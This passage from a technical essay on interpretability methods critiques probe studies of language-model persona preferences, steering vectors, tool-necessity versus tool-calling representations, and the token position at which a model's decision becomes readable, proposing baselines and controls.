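That something might still not depend on the persona. If the probe's errors favour tasks that the evil persona likes, the formula no longer holds, and a score that correlates at 0.87 with the Assistant's utilities could correlate with the evil persona's at anywhere from −0.62 to 0.37. A stricter baseline would be the correlation between the evil persona's utilities and the scores that the Assistant's probe gives on the Assistant's own activations for the same tasks. Any improvement over that value must come from the way the persona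 prompt changes the activations.

Noise in the utilities can also produce a small excess. If the true correlation between two personas is 0.5 and each set of measured utilities has a reliability of 0.8, the measured correlation is 0.4. A probe that recovered A's true utilities exactly would have a correlation of 0.45 with B's measured utilities, and so beat the baseline without reading B's preferences. This noise can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, which makes the evil persona the most informative case.

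### Transfer among all seven

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe for each persona and ran it on every other persona's activations. In all 42 combinations, transfer was positive and exceeded the correlation between the two personas' utilities. Transfer averaged about 0.44, while the utility correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.51. Transfer from one persona to another often differed from transfer the other way, with a median gap of 0.19. The contrarian's probe transferred best even though it predicted its own persona worst, and the slacker's probe showed the reverse.

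The weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. Gilg and colleagues argue that low cosines needn't mean the probes read different features, because different weights can read equivalent features. If the probes do read equivalent features, two personas' probes should give correlated scores on the same activations.

Estimation noise could also lower the cosines, because each probe was trained on 4,000 tasks, fewer than the 5,376 coordinates in each activation. The closest thing to a noise ceiling comes from refitting the Assistant's probe five times, leaving out a different source of tasks each time, which gave vectors with cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original. But these probes share most of their tasks and measured choices, whereas two personas' probes come from separately measured choices. Measuring one persona's choices twice and training a probe on each set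 would give a fairer ceiling.

### Does the score follow the persona?

A related experiment addresses this with a text-encoder control. The team took 500 harmful requests, wrote a benign counterpart to each, and gave the model a reply that fulfilled the request. At the end of the reply, the probe scored harmful requests 4.52 lower than benign ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. A probe trained to predict the same utilities from a separate text encoder scored harmful requests 3.23 lower under the Assistant and still 1.01 lower when the text included the evil persona prompt. The encoder's probe did reverse its scores for true and false statements when a prompt told the model always to lie.

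This control covers the reversal for harmful requests, but not the transfer of 0.243. Testing the transfer would require running the encoder's probe on the evil persona's prompts and correlating its scores with that persona's utilities. The reversal also appeared in only one model and at one token position. At the end of the user's message, where the transfer was measured, the gap between harmful and benign requests shrank towards zero but didn't reverse. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank at both positions but didn't reverse at either.

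### The probes' remaining bias

Among the 30 ordered pairs of personas that exclude the Assistant, a transferred probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, but only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was applied to.

A probe can beat the label correlation and still have this bias. Suppose the two personas' utilities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the transferred score is $2u_A + u_B$. The score then correlates at 0.89 with A's utilities and 0.45 with B's. The transfer correlation of 0.45 is well above the label correlation of zero, but A's preferences account for four-fifths of the score's variance.

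The bias was more towards the training persona than the Assistant. After removing what the target persona's utilities explained, the scores still correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities but only at 0.29 with the Assistant's. This counts against the idea that every persona is a mask over the Assistant's preferences.

Training on several personas improved transfer even though the total number of tasks stayed at 2,000. The average correlation for a persona outside the training set rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. A shared component alongside persona-specific ones would produce this pattern. Part of the gain may arise simply because a larger set of training personas is more likely to include one that resembles the target.

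### Steering other personas with the Assistant's vector

To steer a choice, the team added the Assistant's vector to Gemma's layer 23 activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. Averaged over the six personas, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 at the most negative steering strength to about 0.95 at the most positive. The change for individual personas ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. In the Assistant condition, a random vector of the same length had no effect.

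The vector seems unlikely to work by making the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because the evil persona chose a benign task over a harmful one when the benign task received the positive push. The vector might still make a task more salient instead of more attractive, as Gilg and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the Assistant's vector with each persona's own would need weaker steering, because at probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 a better vector could have little additional effect.

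Ablation gave a different result. Removing the component along the Assistant's direction changed only 1% to 2% of the model's choices, while removing random directions changed 4% to 25%. The effect of random directions is surprising, since a random direction normally carries very little of the variance. The team suggests that many other directions also contribute to the choice. Later layers therefore respond when steering changes the component along the Assistant's direction, but there is no sign that ordinary choices depend on it.

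Results from the larger Qwen model also limit how far the finding generalises. Its probe predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.95, but steering changed the choice probability by at most 0.06 in a pilot with ten task pairs, at the strengths that worked in Gemma. After the team fine-tuned this model to be sadistic, probes barely transferred between the original and sadistic versions, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the original model's probe beat the utility correlation for all 11 fine-tuned characters tested.

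### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared probes for two labels on the same prompts, rather than probes for one label in two conditions. The first label records whether the model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. The second label records whether the model calls the tool when it is available. They tested four models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions.

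At some middle layers, the two probes had moderately similar weight vectors, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. In late layers at the last token, the vectors were nearly orthogonal. Cheng and colleagues show the cosines between the vectors as heat maps for the four models, and give exact values only for a fifth, Llama-3.1-70B. At its last layer and last token, the cosine was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. In their view, this separation explains why a model can recognise that it needs a tool and still not call one.

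The labels offer a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B's arithmetic results were as follows.

| | Called | Not called |
|---|---|---|
| Tool necessary | 438 | 140 |
| Tool unnecessary | 1,526 | 1,896 |

For two binary labels, the correlation is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi=\frac{438\times1896-140\times1526}{\sqrt{578\times3422\times1964\times2036}}\approx0.22$$

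The same calculation for all four models gives low values throughout.

| Model | Arithmetic | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.07 | 0.10 |

If both of Qwen3-8B's probes were perfect, their scores would match the labels, which have a correlation of 0.22. If each score had a correlation of 0.8 with its own label, and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between the scores would be $0.8\times0.8\times0.22$, or 0.14. This is also the probes' Mahalanobis cosine. Accurate probes for these labels would therefore have weakly correlated scores however the model represents the need for a tool. A low similarity between them mostly reflects that the model often calls tools it doesn't need and fails to call ones it does.

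The label correlation doesn't determine the ordinary cosine, which can be high or low for the same pair of scores. It also can't explain why the cosine falls from the middle to the late layers, because the labels are the same at every layer. The two signals may separate with depth, but the drop could also come from changes in the covariance of the activations or the accuracy of the necessity probe, so the comparison needs mean differences and noise ceilings at each layer.

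### Evidence for a gap between recognising and acting

The claimed gap doesn't depend on the cosine. Cheng and colleagues also used the necessity probe to control the model, forcing a tool call when the probe predicted that one was necessary and blocking calls otherwise. The model's action then follows the probe, so the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate on questions outside its training set. A useful baseline is a model that never calls a tool, whose mismatch rate is the share of questions that need one.

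| Model and questions | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, probe decides | Mismatch, no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The last column uses all the questions, so it is only approximately comparable. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, never calling the calculator would also give most of the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B gives better evidence. Its activations contain information about which arithmetic problems it will fail, but its tool calls depend little on that information.

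The team also checked whether each question actually needed a tool, what the probe predicted, and what the model did. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the action was wrong. Accurate probes guarantee this result. If the probe is wrong on 9.4% of questions and the action is wrong on 41.6%, then the probe must be right and the action wrong on at least 32.2% of all questions.

It remains uncertain whether the readable signal amounts to recognition. Hard arithmetic problems have more terms and longer numbers, so a classifier that sees only the text might also predict failure. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models directly whether a tool was necessary, their answers on arithmetic correlated only weakly with actual necessity (0.07 to 0.23).

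Training the necessity probe only on questions where the model made no call could give stronger evidence for the gap. If the probe still beats a text baseline, the activations contain information about necessity beyond both the wording and the action. A researcher could also separate the effects of necessity and calling, as in the answer-word example. Averaging the necessity difference within called and uncalled questions gives one vector, and averaging the calling difference within necessary and unnecessary questions gives another. The correlation between the labels then no longer contributes to the cosine between the two vectors.

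Steering with both vectors would provide a causal test. Cheng and colleagues steered with the action probe's vector and corrected 66% to 100% of the mismatched calls. They did not steer with the necessity vector because, they argued, no output faithfully shows what the model recognises. But a test could measure its effect on both the tool calls and the model's answers about whether it needs a tool. If the necessity vector changed those answers but not the calls, while the action vector changed the calls, the case for a gap would be much stronger.

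### When the decision becomes readable

These comparisons apply both probes at the same token position. That makes sense only if the model has reached the decision by that token, and two studies of models that write out their reasoning report conflicting results about when this happens.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. The probes' AUROC was already above 0.90 before the first reasoning token, on both benchmarks and for both models. It dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early predictions agreed with those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Some of this early information may come from the prompt's wording, because some prompts list no tools and a text classifier could learn that no call follows them.

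Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered with the mean difference from before the reasoning. At the highest strengths, this flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered one set the volume to 100. Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. But this control may have been weaker than the main intervention, because the researchers describe applying the unrelated vectors during generation, whereas the tool vector also acted on the prompt.

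In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the decision appeared much later. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for a text baseline. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 only at the end. By then the model may have written down its conclusion, so the final probe could be detecting that text.

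By contrast, when Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to answer without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt could read its decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with only 0.62 for the text baseline. If a researcher compared probes from the two versions at that token, the fine-tuned version's weight vector would reflect its decision, while the original's would reflect little more than the wording of the prompt. The cosine between the vectors could be near zero even if both versions eventually represent the decision along the same direction.

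The format of the prompt matters too. The late result came from three-line excerpts. In full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline, and probes trained on the excerpts performed near chance there. A persona prompt or a new format could likewise change when a decision becomes readable, and the cosine at a fixed token would then fall even if the decision's direction stayed the same.

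A token can also hold several parts of a decision. The persona study copied the activation at the end of the user's message into a run with the two tasks in reverse order. At layers 28 to 34, this flipped more than half of Gemma's choices. The copied activation still flipped about 31% of choices when the second run contained two unrelated tasks, compared with 84% when it contained the same tasks. The token therefore seems to carry the chosen position ("the second one") as well as the chosen task. A probe trained on that token could learn the position, just as a refusal probe can learn the answer word, unless each task appears equally often in both positions.

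Before comparing two conditions, a researcher can plot each probe's AUROC and its text baseline at several token positions, then choose a position where both probes clearly beat their baselines. If no such position exists, the researcher can train each probe at the token where the decision becomes readable in that condition, using separate data to choose the token. Stopping the reasoning just before it states a conclusion keeps the written answer out of both vectors, but in cases like the speaking task, the decision may not yet be readable there.
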